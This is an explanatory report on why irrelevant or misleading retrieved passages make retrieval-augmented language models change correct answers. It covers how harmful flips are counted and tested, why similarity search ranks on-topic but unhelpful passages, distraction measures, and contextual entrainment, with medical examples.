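# How irrelevant or misleading passages make retrieval-augmented language models change correct answers

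## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what counts as a flipped answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a way of answering questions in which a large language model first receives passages found by a search. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. If it receives only a question, it answers from its training alone, and researchers call the result a closed-book answer. RAG searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that best match the question to the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it writes. These passages often help, but some are irrelevant, outdated or wrong, and the model may then fail to give the correct answer it would have given without them.

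### From documents to an answer

The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), and most systems still follow its outline. The system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. Software first cuts them into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and the system stores the vectors in an index. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts that belong together (the next section explains how).

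When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever, the component that does the searching, compares this vector with those in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The product q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the division removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the k with the highest scores, the "top-k". Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10 passages, while Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used up to 100 in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. Some systems score passages by the words they share with the question, and some add a reranker,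 a slower second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the list.

Finally, the system combines an instruction, the passages and the question into a prompt, and the model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. The instruction varies between studies. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) told their models to extract the answer from the documents and to reply with a fixed code if no document contained it. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) let the model use its own knowledge as well and told it that the evidence might be irrelevant.

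One thing has changed since 2020, and it matters for what follows. The original system did not put all the passages into one prompt. It worked out the probability of an answer separately for each passage and then took a weighted sum:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The weights came from the retriever, so a poorly matched passage had little effect on the answer. Most systems now simply paste all top-k passages into a single prompt, which Cao and colleagues note has become practical because models can read long inputs. The prompt usually omits the retriever's scores, so the model receives the tenth passage as plain text, just like the first, and has to work out which passages to rely on.

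People accept the added complexity of retrieval for two main reasons. First, a model's training stops at some date and what it has learned is hard to change, whereas a document in the index is easy to replace. Second, when an answer rests on a passage, a reader can open the source and check it. Both reasons matter greatly in medicine because, as Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, guidelines and drug information change often and clinicians want to see the evidence behind a recommendation. The same team had medical experts judge the passages retrieved for 200 medical questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, so prompts normally contain mostly irrelevant material, at least in that setting.

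### Four kinds of passage

A useful way to sort passages is by what they offer for a particular question, such as "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", asked about the president. The distracting passage below is slightly shortened from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), and the others are invented examples.

| Kind | What it offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct answer | "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky on February 12, 1809." |
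| Distracting | The right topic, but no answer | "Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, was born August 1, 1843." |
| Random | Nothing to do with the question | "Seawater freezes at about −2 °C." |
| Misleading | Support for a wrong answer | "Abraham Lincoln was born in Pennsylvania in 1744." |

The last sentence is true of the president's grandfather, who had the same name. A misleading passage need not contain a falsehood. It may be out of date or describe someone else. A medical equivalent would be a passage that gives the correct dose for a different drug. This report uses "post-retrieval noise" for any retrieved text in the prompt that does not help the model answer correctly, whether irrelevant or misleading.

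The line between distracting and misleading passages is not sharp. The sentence about Robert Lincoln makes no claim about his father's birth, yet it gives a date that a careless reader could mistake for the answer. Amiraz and colleagues also wrote passages that mention a wrong answer without asserting it. Some deny it ("it is a common misconception that ..."), some place it in an imagined situation, and some hedge it with "may have". Large experiments involve too many passages for researchers to judge these differences by hand, so they sort them by fixed rules. Cuconasu and colleagues call a passage gold if the dataset's makers linked it to the question, distracting if it scores highly but lacks the correct answer, and random if they drew it blindly from the collection.

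The kind of passage also doesn't determine what the model will do with it. Even a passage that contains the correct answer can lead the model to a wrong one. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the second wife of Henry VIII, and it correctly answered Anne Boleyn. When they gave it retrieved passages and asked it to reconsider, it switched to Anne of Cleves. The top passage, about a film on the king's life, named Anne Boleyn as the second wife and mentioned Anne of Cleves further on.

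### Counting flips

A case like that one is a harmful flip, in which the model answers a question correctly closed-book but wrongly once passages are in the prompt. A helpful flip is the reverse. The idea comes from research on software updates. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) traces the term "negative flip" to a 2021 paper by Yan and colleagues, who used it for a case that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. *RAGFlip* compares two retrievers, while this report compares the same model with and without passages.

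Counting flips requires asking every question with and without passages and marking both answers by the same standard. Each question then falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right only without passages (a harmful flip), or right only with them (a helpful flip). In an invented example, if a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right closed-book, and adding passages causes 60 harmful flips and 50 helpful ones, it gets 690 right with passages.

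| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 640 (kept) | 60 (harmful flips) | 700 |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 50 (helpful flips) | 250 (still wrong) | 300 |
| **Total** | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, even though the passages changed whether the answer was right for 110 questions. The harmful flip rate is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of questions the model initially answered correctly, which here is 60/700, or 8.6%.

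Kashani Motlagh and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary systems that both gain 3 points of accuracy. One repairs 3% of answers and damages none, while the other repairs 13% and damages 10%, so only the second has correct answers that need protecting. Ning found this kind of cancellation in real data after enlarging the document collection behind a RAG system. In 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference and 34 began to match it, so accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

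How large the harm appears depends on the denominator. Dividing the 60 harmful flips by all 1,000 questions gives 6%, which is how Kashani Motlagh and colleagues report harm. Cao and colleagues use a "no-degradation rate", the share of questions on which the model does at least as well with passages as without, which here would be 94%. Both figures are valid, but they depend on how much the model knew beforehand. A stronger model with 900 closed-book successes and the same 8.6% harmful flip rate would suffer about 77 harmful flips, and its no-degradation rate would drop to about 92% because it had more correct answers to lose. Cao and colleagues gave this explanation for why larger models scored lower on their measure. The harmful flip rate removes this distortion, so it is better for comparing models.

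Researchers also have to decide whether an abstention, where the model declines to answer, counts as a flipped answer. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) asked a small model which team the American football player Kaepernick had played for. Without retrieved passages, it named the San Francisco 49ers, but with them it replied that it did not have enough information. Fasolino reasonably counts this as a lost answer, because the user no longer gets it. But a good study reports refusals and confident errors separately, because the difference matters a great deal to a user such as a doctor.

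### Is the net change real?

The difference between 60 losses and 50 gains could be luck. The standard way to check is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two conditions disagree, 110 in this case. If the passages pushed in neither direction, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 turns up in about 39% of such runs of 110 tosses. By convention, researchers call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, so these results don't show that the passages made the model worse overall.

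A shortcut formula, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives in its appendix, leads to the same place:

χ² = (|60 − 50| − 1)² / (60 + 50) = 81/110 ≈ 0.74

With 110 changed answers, the split would have to reach 66 to 44 to pass the significance threshold of 3.84. How lopsided the split is can matter more than how many answers changed. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), only nine answers changed, eight for the better and one for the worse, and that split has a probability of about 4%.

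McNemar's test compares the number of losses with the number of gains, so its result for the 1,000 questions does not show that retrieval is harmless. With 300 losses and 300 gains, the test would find even less evidence of a difference, despite the many correct answers lost. The test also cannot determine whether the passages caused the 60 harmful flips.

### Why a flip count needs a control

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Some answers therefore change when the same question is asked again. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called a model consistent on a question if it picked the same option at least nine times. At a low temperature, one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was consistent on only 79%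 of a set of general-knowledge questions. Although individual answers changed, its accuracy hardly varied between runs, averaging 64.5% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

In the invented example, if the model has a 50% chance of answering 140 of the 1,000 questions correctly each time, it gets about 70 of them right on a first closed-book run. On a second closed-book run, it gets about 35 of those 70 wrong and about 35 of the other 70 right. Accuracy is still 70%, but there are 35 "harmful flips" without any passages. If the model's chance on these questions stays at 50% when the passages are added to the prompt, only about 25 of the 60 harmful flips are due to the passages, and the harmful flip rate they cause is nearer 3.6% than 8.6%. The fall in accuracy doesn't need this correction, because the chance gains and losses cancel.

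The remedy is a repeat-run control, in which researchers ask the same questions again with nothing changed and count how many answers differ. Ning used this control to compare a smaller document collection with a larger one. Answers from the two collections differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. But answers from the same collection, with the same passages in the prompt, differed 10.9% of the time, which leaves 10.25 percentage points attributable to the change of collection. Comparing wording would have been almost useless, since about three quarters of the repeated answers were worded differently even when nothing had changed.

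The size of the correction depends on the model and its settings, so each study has to measure its own. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, three medium-sized models were consistent on more than 95% of questions at their steadiest setting. Fasolino ran identical prompts twice through a small model at a very low temperature and got word-for-word the same answer in 88.4% of 147 pairs, with 115 correct answers in one run and 114 in the other. Larger or newer models aren't necessarily consistent, since Ning's 10.9% came from a hosted 2026 model. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated answers look steady, but when a model only barely favors the correct answer, any change to the prompt may still flip it, whatever the added text contains.

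Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can also reduce random variation before answers are compared. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, studied models that judge how original a research idea is. When a model judged one idea at a time, they asked it three times and took the majority verdict, both with and without retrieved papers. Voting makes the result more stable when the model favors one answer, but not when it is equally likely to give either. A stricter rule would count a flip only if the model is right in all three runs without passages and wrong in all three runs with them. Such flips are hard to attribute to chance, but the rule misses many cases where passages did make the model less accurate. If passages cut a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 90% to 40%, the rule would count a flip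 only about 16% of the time.

If the budget allows, it is best to ask each question many times in both conditions and compare the two success rates. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that in paired comparisons across many benchmarks, the randomness in a model's answers typically exceeded the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces that randomness. A harmful flip rate from one run in each condition includes an unknown share of random flips, so it probably overstates the effect of the passages.

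## Why does similarity search return passages that mislead?

A retriever ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's vector. Its training determines what counts as close, which in practice is roughly "on the same topic". A passage about the right disease can therefore rank first even if it concerns the wrong patients or doesn't contain the answer.

### How training decides what is close

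A dense retriever is one that compares vectors. Developers train its encoder on questions, each supplied with a passage that answers it and others that don't match, called negatives. Training adjusts the encoder to raise the question's similarity to the matching passage and lower its similarity to the negatives, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes.

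The number that training tries to reduce is a contrastive loss, most often a version called InfoNCE. For a question q, its matching passage d⁺ and a set of negatives d⁻, *GRACE* (2025) writes it as:

L = −log [ exp(sim(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity from the previous section, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. The fraction in square brackets works like the probability of picking the matching passage from the set. When it is close to 1, the loss is close to 0 and the encoder hardly changes.

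The encoder learns mainly from negatives that look like the right answer. Suppose τ is 0.05, the matching passage scores 0.8 and two negatives score 0.2. The loss is then about 0.00001, so training has almost nothing to correct. If one of the negatives scores 0.7 instead, the loss is about 0.13, roughly 10,000 times as large.

Most negatives, the passages a retriever is trained to reject, don't teach it to distinguish between passages on the same topic. The easiest way to get negatives is to process many question-passage pairs together and use the other questions' passages, a method that *GRACE* credits to Karpukhin and colleagues (2020). For a question about blood pressure in pregnancy, those passages might be about football or volcanoes. An encoder can reject them by topic without learning to separate advice for pregnant women from advice for everyone else. *RzenEmbed* (2025) calls this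 the dominance of easy negatives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, warns that a retriever trained on easy negatives may fail to tell relevant passages from similar irrelevant ones.

The standard remedy is to add hard negatives to the training data. Developers usually find these by running an existing retriever and taking high-ranked passages that nobody has marked as relevant. Some of these passages do answer the question, and training on them pushes good passages away from the questions they answer. Amiraz and colleagues mention discarding candidates that score above some threshold, but this presumably also removes some of the near misses that would have been most useful for training the encoder.

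Even with better negatives, the system still computes each passage's vector in advance, so the same few hundred numbers must represent the passage for every question it might answer. A detail that is decisive for one patient may barely change those numbers.

### Searching by shared words

The older alternative is to count words. The usual formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word t in the question:

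score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length(d) / average length) )

Here f(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in passage d, and IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for words that few passages contain. The constants k₁ and b limit how much a passage gains from repeating a word or from being long. With the common settings k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes 1 × IDF. Ten occurrences contribute about 2.2 × IDF, and the contribution can't exceed 2.5 × IDF however often the word occurs.

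BM25 works well when the question contains a rare, exact term such as a drug name. It fails when the passage uses another word for the same thing, because it matches words and can't connect "hypertension" with the abbreviation "HTN". Dense retrieval doesn't always close this gap. In a case from *DR.EHR* (2025), a general-purpose embedding model ranked the passage containing "HTN" only 15th for the query "hypertension", with a cosine similarity of 0.61. A model trained on health records ranked it first, at 0.89. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers can also rank short passages, or passages that repeat the question's wording, above the one that holds the evidence.

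Keyword search can also return passages that match a question's topic but don't answer it. A general guideline on high blood pressure contains nearly every word of a question about high blood pressure in pregnancy. BM25 would give extra weight to "pregnancy" in a general medical library, where the word is fairly uncommon, but in a library of maternity guidelines the word appears in nearly every document, so its IDF is low. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a similar flaw in keyword search on PubMed, the main database of medical papers, where a study of a different patient population can rank near the top because its keywords match.

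### Treating high blood pressure in pregnancy

A toy example shows how similarity search can rank the wrong passage first. Suppose an encoder produces only three numbers, which measure how strongly a text concerns hypertension, treatment and pregnancy. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, which rarely have such clear individual meanings. The question is "treatment of high blood pressure in pregnancy".

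| Text | Hypertension | Treatment | Pregnancy | Cosine with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| General guideline | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Pregnancy passage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

For the general guideline, the calculation is:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0) / (1.241 × 1.273) = 1.53 / 1.58 ≈ 0.97

For the pregnancy passage, it is:

(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (1.241 × 1.105) = 1.04 / 1.37 ≈ 0.76

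The general guideline ranks first even though it doesn't cover pregnancy. This is dangerous because such guidelines often recommend ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood pressure drugs that can harm a fetus. The guideline may still be correct throughout for the patients it was written for.

The result depends on how heavily the encoder weights the last two words of the question. If the question's pregnancy value were above about 0.62 instead of 0.3, the pregnancy passage would rank first. A doctor rules out some drugs for any pregnant patient, but in cosine similarity, pregnancy is only one term in a sum, so a strong match on the other terms can outweigh it.

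### Other ways to match the topic and miss the patient

Real retrievers often make this kind of error. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied systems that check medical claims against a library of 30.3 million passages. The claims came from AI-written answers about mental health and prenatal care. An AI judge graded 200 retrieved passages for each of four retrievers, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 50. With the best retriever, 56.5% of passages matched the claim's exact subject, but only 27% matched its clinical scope, such as the group of patients it covered, and another 56% were too broad or too narrow.

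Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages passed all five of the team's tests, which also covered the source, how the text was split, and whether the passage took a position on the claim. Passing all five is a strict standard, and searching with a claim differs from searching with a patient's question. Still, the gap between 56.5% and 27% is what we would expect if similarity mostly measures topic.

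Negation causes a related mismatch. "Recommended in pregnancy" and "not recommended in pregnancy" differ by one word, so their vectors tend to lie close together. This is often harmless, since either sentence gives the model the information it needs, but it causes problems when a question excludes something. A search for blood pressure drugs other than ACE inhibitors is likely to return passages about ACE inhibitors. *E-SENS* (2026) lists several tests of this weakness, including NevIR, which uses pairs of texts that differ only in a negation, and ExcluIR, which pairs the document that answers the question with a misleading one. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) found that a biomedical search system retrieved more contradicting evidence when it searched for support and contradiction separately. The paper attributes this to dense retrieval alone capturing topical similarity but missing logical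 similarity.

The right treatment can depend as much on a disease's stage as on which disease it is. Early breast cancer usually calls for surgery, while cancer that has spread usually calls for drug treatment, but passages about the two share most of their vocabulary. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a maternal health assistant for India, separates "direct" evidence, which bears on the answer, from "related" evidence, which is on topic but insufficient. Its example of a dangerous omission is a passage that covers the right condition but leaves out when to escalate care.

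Long case histories dilute the question. A doctor may paste in a page about a patient's asthma, knee surgery and current medicines, then ask in one line which antibiotic to use. The encoder compresses the page and the question into a single vector, which may be closer to passages about asthma than to passages about antibiotics.

Rewording a query can be enough to change what the search returns. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, built an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar and described the same patient to it in two ways. With "severe nausea", the search found a treatment section that named suitable drugs. With "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, it missed that section, which was still in the library. It returned a definition from the same source and a study exercise asking students to find out the treatment, and the assistant's answer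 mentioned only "an antiemetic" without naming one.

Similarity scores contain some information about a passage's usefulness, but too little for a system to filter out bad passages by discarding those with low scores. Ren tested this on 6,228 passages that an AI judge had graded for relevance. A relevant passage had a higher cosine similarity than an irrelevant one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About a fifth of the passages were highly relevant. A cutoff of 0.50 kept 90% of those, but only 26% of all the passages it kept were highly relevant. Raising the cutoff to 0.60 increased that share to 41% but discarded three quarters of the highly relevant passages.

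### Measuring how much a passage distracts

Some irrelevant passages do more damage than others, and Amiraz and colleagues found a way to put a number on the difference. They gave a model a question and one passage that lacked the answer. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passage, to ignore its own knowledge, and to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain the answer. They defined the distracting effect of passage p for question q as:

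DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A value near 0 means the model almost certainly abstains, and a value near 1 means it almost certainly answers anyway. The measurement takes little compute because the researchers only read the probability the model assigns to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", without having it generate any text.

They collected passages for about 4,700 general-knowledge questions. Some came from an ordinary dense search of Wikipedia, with and without a reranker. Others came from an altered search that subtracted the correct answer's vector from the question's, which favors passages similar to the question but not to its answer. A language model wrote the rest, in four styles. For a question about fifth-anniversary gifts, for instance, a passage in the imagined-situation style described a hunting trip that couples supposedly took in ancient Rome. The team removed any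 passage that stated or implied the correct answer.

The table shows how often each method produced the most distracting passage for a question, measured on Llama-3.1-8B. Ties count for every method involved, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Source of the passage | Most distracting, % of questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search with reranker | 52.0 |
| Ordinary search | 41.3 |
| Answer-avoiding search with reranker | 35.1 |
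| Written: denies a wrong answer | 27.2 |
| Written: hedges a wrong answer | 24.3 |
| Answer-avoiding search | 21.5 |
| Written: imagined situation | 18.8 |
| Written: related topic only | 12.4 |

Ordinary search results distracted the model more often than passages written to distract it. Passages that merely stayed on topic distracted it least often, which suggests that a shared topic alone is not what misleads the model. The most distracting passages seem to contain something that could pass for an answer. One question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the correct answer was April 2005. A retrieved passage correctly stated that episodes dubbed by another company aired there from September 29, 2007. This passage had the maximum distracting effect, 1.0, on all seven models in the study. A small Llama model given this passage after one with the correct date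 answered September 29, 2007.

Irrelevant passages also tend to be more distracting when they rank higher. Their average distracting effect fell steadily from the first position to the twentieth, and reranking raised it among the top five. Amiraz and colleagues attribute this to selection: the retriever has already scored a top-ranked irrelevant passage as relevant, and after reranking, the reranker has too. They also confirmed a finding by Jin and colleagues (2024) that stronger retrievers return irrelevant passages that are more distracting. These averages don't show that rerankers make answers worse overall, because they leave out relevant passages, which a good reranker also moves up.

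How much a passage distracts seems to depend on both the passage and the model reading it. Amiraz and colleagues compared how their seven models ranked the same passages and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that the effect is intrinsic to the passage and depends little on the model, which seems too strong for correlations of this size. One passage about the origin of "roses are red" had an effect of 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.05 on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the disagreement comes from Falcon-3-3B, a small model that often ignored the instruction to abstain. A developer could use one model to find passages likely to distract another, but would still have to test the second model.

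### Does a distracting passage matter when the answer is there too?

In the same study, the researchers then put a distracting passage next to a gold one, using questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They called a distractor "weak" if its effect was below 0.2 and "hard" if it was above 0.8. They tried both orders of the two passages and averaged the results.

| Model | Gold passage alone | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Points lost to hard distractor |
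|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |

A single hard distractor lowered every model's score by between about 6 and 11.5 points, even though the correct answer was in the prompt. Weak distractors lowered the scores of the two larger Llama models by a point or less. Size helped somewhat, but the 70-billion-parameter model still lost 5.9 points, compared with 6.7 for the 8-billion one. These figures are evidence that hard distractors do more harm than weak ones, but the models date from 2024, so the figures are a less reliable guide to how much a current model would lose.

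The distracting effect measures failure to abstain, not harmful flips. A model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory has also failed to abstain, so the passage gets a high score even though it didn't mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues recognize this and use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since a habit of answering from memory should affect all of them about equally. They considered comparing answers with and without the passage, which would have come closer to counting flips, but preferred their own measure partly because it takes little compute and requires no assumptions about what the model already knows.

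The accuracy table doesn't count flips either. Its baseline is a prompt with the gold passage, not a closed-book answer, and it gives only net changes, so any newly correct answers would offset lost ones.

### Good retrieval scores and bad answers

Developers usually test a retriever on its own, with measures designed for people using a search engine. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) divides 1 by the position of the first relevant result and averages this over all questions. nDCG adds up the relevance of the results, with less weight for those further down, and compares the total with the total for the best possible order. Both give an irrelevant result zero, which makes sense for a person who can skip it.

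In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, which were either all weak distractors or all hard ones. Standard retrieval measures give the two sets the same score, but Llama-3.1-8B answered 89.4% of questions correctly with the weak distractors and 82.2% with the hard ones. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87.8% to 78.7%.

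Their alternative is called UDCG, for Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain. It starts from the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining when it receives a passage alone. This probability counts as a positive utility u⁺ if the passage is relevant and as a negative utility u⁻ if it isn't. For k passages:

UDCG = σ( (1/k) × Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) × Σ u⁻ )

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and γ, which the team set to 1/3, gives distracting passages less weight than useful ones. Suppose one of five passages is relevant, with a utility of 0.9. If the other four each have a distracting effect of 0.1, the sum is 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15 and UDCG is about 0.54. If each has an effect of 0.9, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06 and UDCG falls to about 0.49. MRR and nDCG would not change if the relevant passage kept the same rank.

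To test the measure, the researchers built ten sets of five passages for each question. They checked whether a high score went with a correct answer, a middling score with an abstention and a low score with an error. The standard measures predicted these outcomes only moderately well, and UDCG did better. Averaged over six models and five datasets, the correlation was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for plain precision (the share of passages that are relevant) and 0.64 for UDCG. The gap between nDCG and UDCG was smaller on the biomedical questions, where nDCG reached 0.70 and UDCG 0.75.

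The penalty for distraction accounts for only part of the improvement. On Natural Questions, precision averages 0.55. Grading relevant passages by whether the model can use them raises this to 0.58, and subtracting the distracting effect raises it to 0.61. The test also favors UDCG, because both the measure and the final prompt depend on how readily the model abstains. An answer counted as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage, so a model that ignored bad passages and answered from memory got no credit. UDCG can help to choose between retrievers, but it cannot measure how often passages turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

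The researchers also used their utility scores to choose the best five of 25 retrieved passages for each question. Compared with choosing by relevance labels alone, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 10.6% to 4.9%, while correct answers rose only from 73.5% to 75.1%. Most of the avoided errors became abstentions. The experiment relied on perfect knowledge of which passages were relevant, so its results are an upper bound for a working system.

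A better retriever may also make no difference to the answers. When Ren replaced the embedding model in the midwives' assistant, the share of useful passages for a set of Kenyan patient cases rose from 27% to 40%, but the share of key facts in the answers stayed at about 12.5%. The small model that wrote those answers often just told the user to see a doctor. A new prompt nearly stopped this, but with that prompt the better retriever still raised the share of key facts only from 26.8% to 27.9%.

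### Do medical embedding models do better?

An encoder trained on medical text might avoid some of these mistakes. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) compared ten embedding models with BM25 on three collections of 500 documents each: medical transcriptions, published case reports and AI-written clinical notes. Each query came from one document, and the search had to find that document. Results were scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), and a document ranked below tenth scored zero.

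No method scored highest in every test. With keyword queries, Nomic, a general-purpose model, scored highest on the transcriptions, at 0.77 against 0.69 for BM25, but on the case reports BM25 scored 0.88 and the best embedding model only 0.57. Across all the tests of embedding models, the choice of model explained 41% of the variation in scores, the type of document 25%, and the form of the query 19%. BioLORD's score on the case reports rose from 0.23 to 0.88 when the query changed from keywords to full sentences.

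The test may favor BM25, because the full-sentence queries were usually copied from the document's opening. Mikkelsen repeated part of it with queries that shared fewer words with the documents. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.70, which suggests that the original queries had not inflated the scores overall, though the new ones may also have been easier. The models ranked in roughly the same order, and BM25 still scored 0.98 on the case reports with full-sentence queries. But a collection of 500 documents contains far fewer near misses than a library of millions, and Mikkelsen did not have a model generate answers. The study can help a hospital choose a search method, but it provides no evidence on how often the other documents in the list would mislead a model.

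Two of the best-known medical encoders, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, ranked near the bottom on every collection. Their developers had trained them to fill in missing words in medical text, without the contrastive training that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. As a result, almost all their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Two documents picked at random had an average cosine above 0.90, which makes good matches hard to tell from bad ones. BioLORD, which had contrastive training on similar text, averaged between 0.25 and 0.40 and retrieved three to five times as well. But contrastive training on medical text does not guarantee good retrieval. MedCPT was trained that way on medical searches, yet in the claim-checking study by Huang and colleagues, only 2% of its passages passed all five tests, compared with 14.5% for the general-purpose Qwen3.

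## What happens inside the model when a passage changes its answer?

A model given retrieved passages has two sources for its answer: what it learned in training, which is stored in billions of fixed numbers called weights, and the text in the prompt. Both affect the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A harmful flip occurs when the passages make a wrong word more likely than the right one. In the best-studied mechanism, a word becomes more likely simply because it appears in the prompt.

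### How words in the prompt reach the answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model used in most of the studies below, has 32 layers.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Feed-forward networks work on one token at a time and add information associated with it, so that the vector for "Germany" comes to reflect facts about the country. Attention heads move information from one token to another. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, a head adds this vector:

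o = Σ αₚ × W xₚ

Here xₚ is the vector at position p, W is a grid of numbers fixed in training, and αₚ is the share of the head's attention that position p receives, with all shares adding up to 1. In some heads, W preserves the token's identity, so these heads copy tokens. If most of a copying head's attention falls on "Moscow", its output points toward "Moscow". Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intrusion Pathway* by swapping the content at one position while holding the attention shares fixed. The copying heads' output moved toward the new token and away from the old one.

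After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token t a score called a logit, ℓ, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σ exp(ℓᵤ)

The sum runs over all tokens u. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7, and adding 4 multiplies them by about 55.

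### Contextual entrainment

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call it "contextual entrainment" when a token becomes more likely after it appears in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant to the question. They turned 15 kinds of simple facts, such as capitals, currencies and the colors of fruit, into questions. They put a short text before each question and measured how much the logits changed for the correct answer and for a word from the added text. They tested five models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B.

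The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B. In the examples, the question is what color mangoes are on the inside, and the dataset's answer is orange.

| Added text | Example | Correct answer's logit | Added word's logit | Correct answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 16.7 → 17.5 | 8.9 → 13.0 | 7.8 → 4.5 |
| Irrelevant fact | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 16.7 → 15.5 | 3.1 → 8.0 | 13.6 → 7.5 |
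| Random word | "Promotion" | 16.7 → 15.5 | 3.2 → 7.2 | 13.5 → 8.3 |

Even a random word gained 4 logits. All five models showed the effect, including one that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Researchers already knew that when a phrase occurs twice, a model tends to continue it the second time as it was continued the first, but entrainment occurs even without a repeated phrase.

A passage's meaning still affects how strongly it pushes the model toward a word. When placed before a question about which continent Greece is on, the false sentence "Japan is in Africa" pushed the model toward "Africa" more than the true sentence "Japan is in Asia" pushed it toward "Asia". Neither sentence is about Greece, so the false one did not contradict what the model had learned about Greece.

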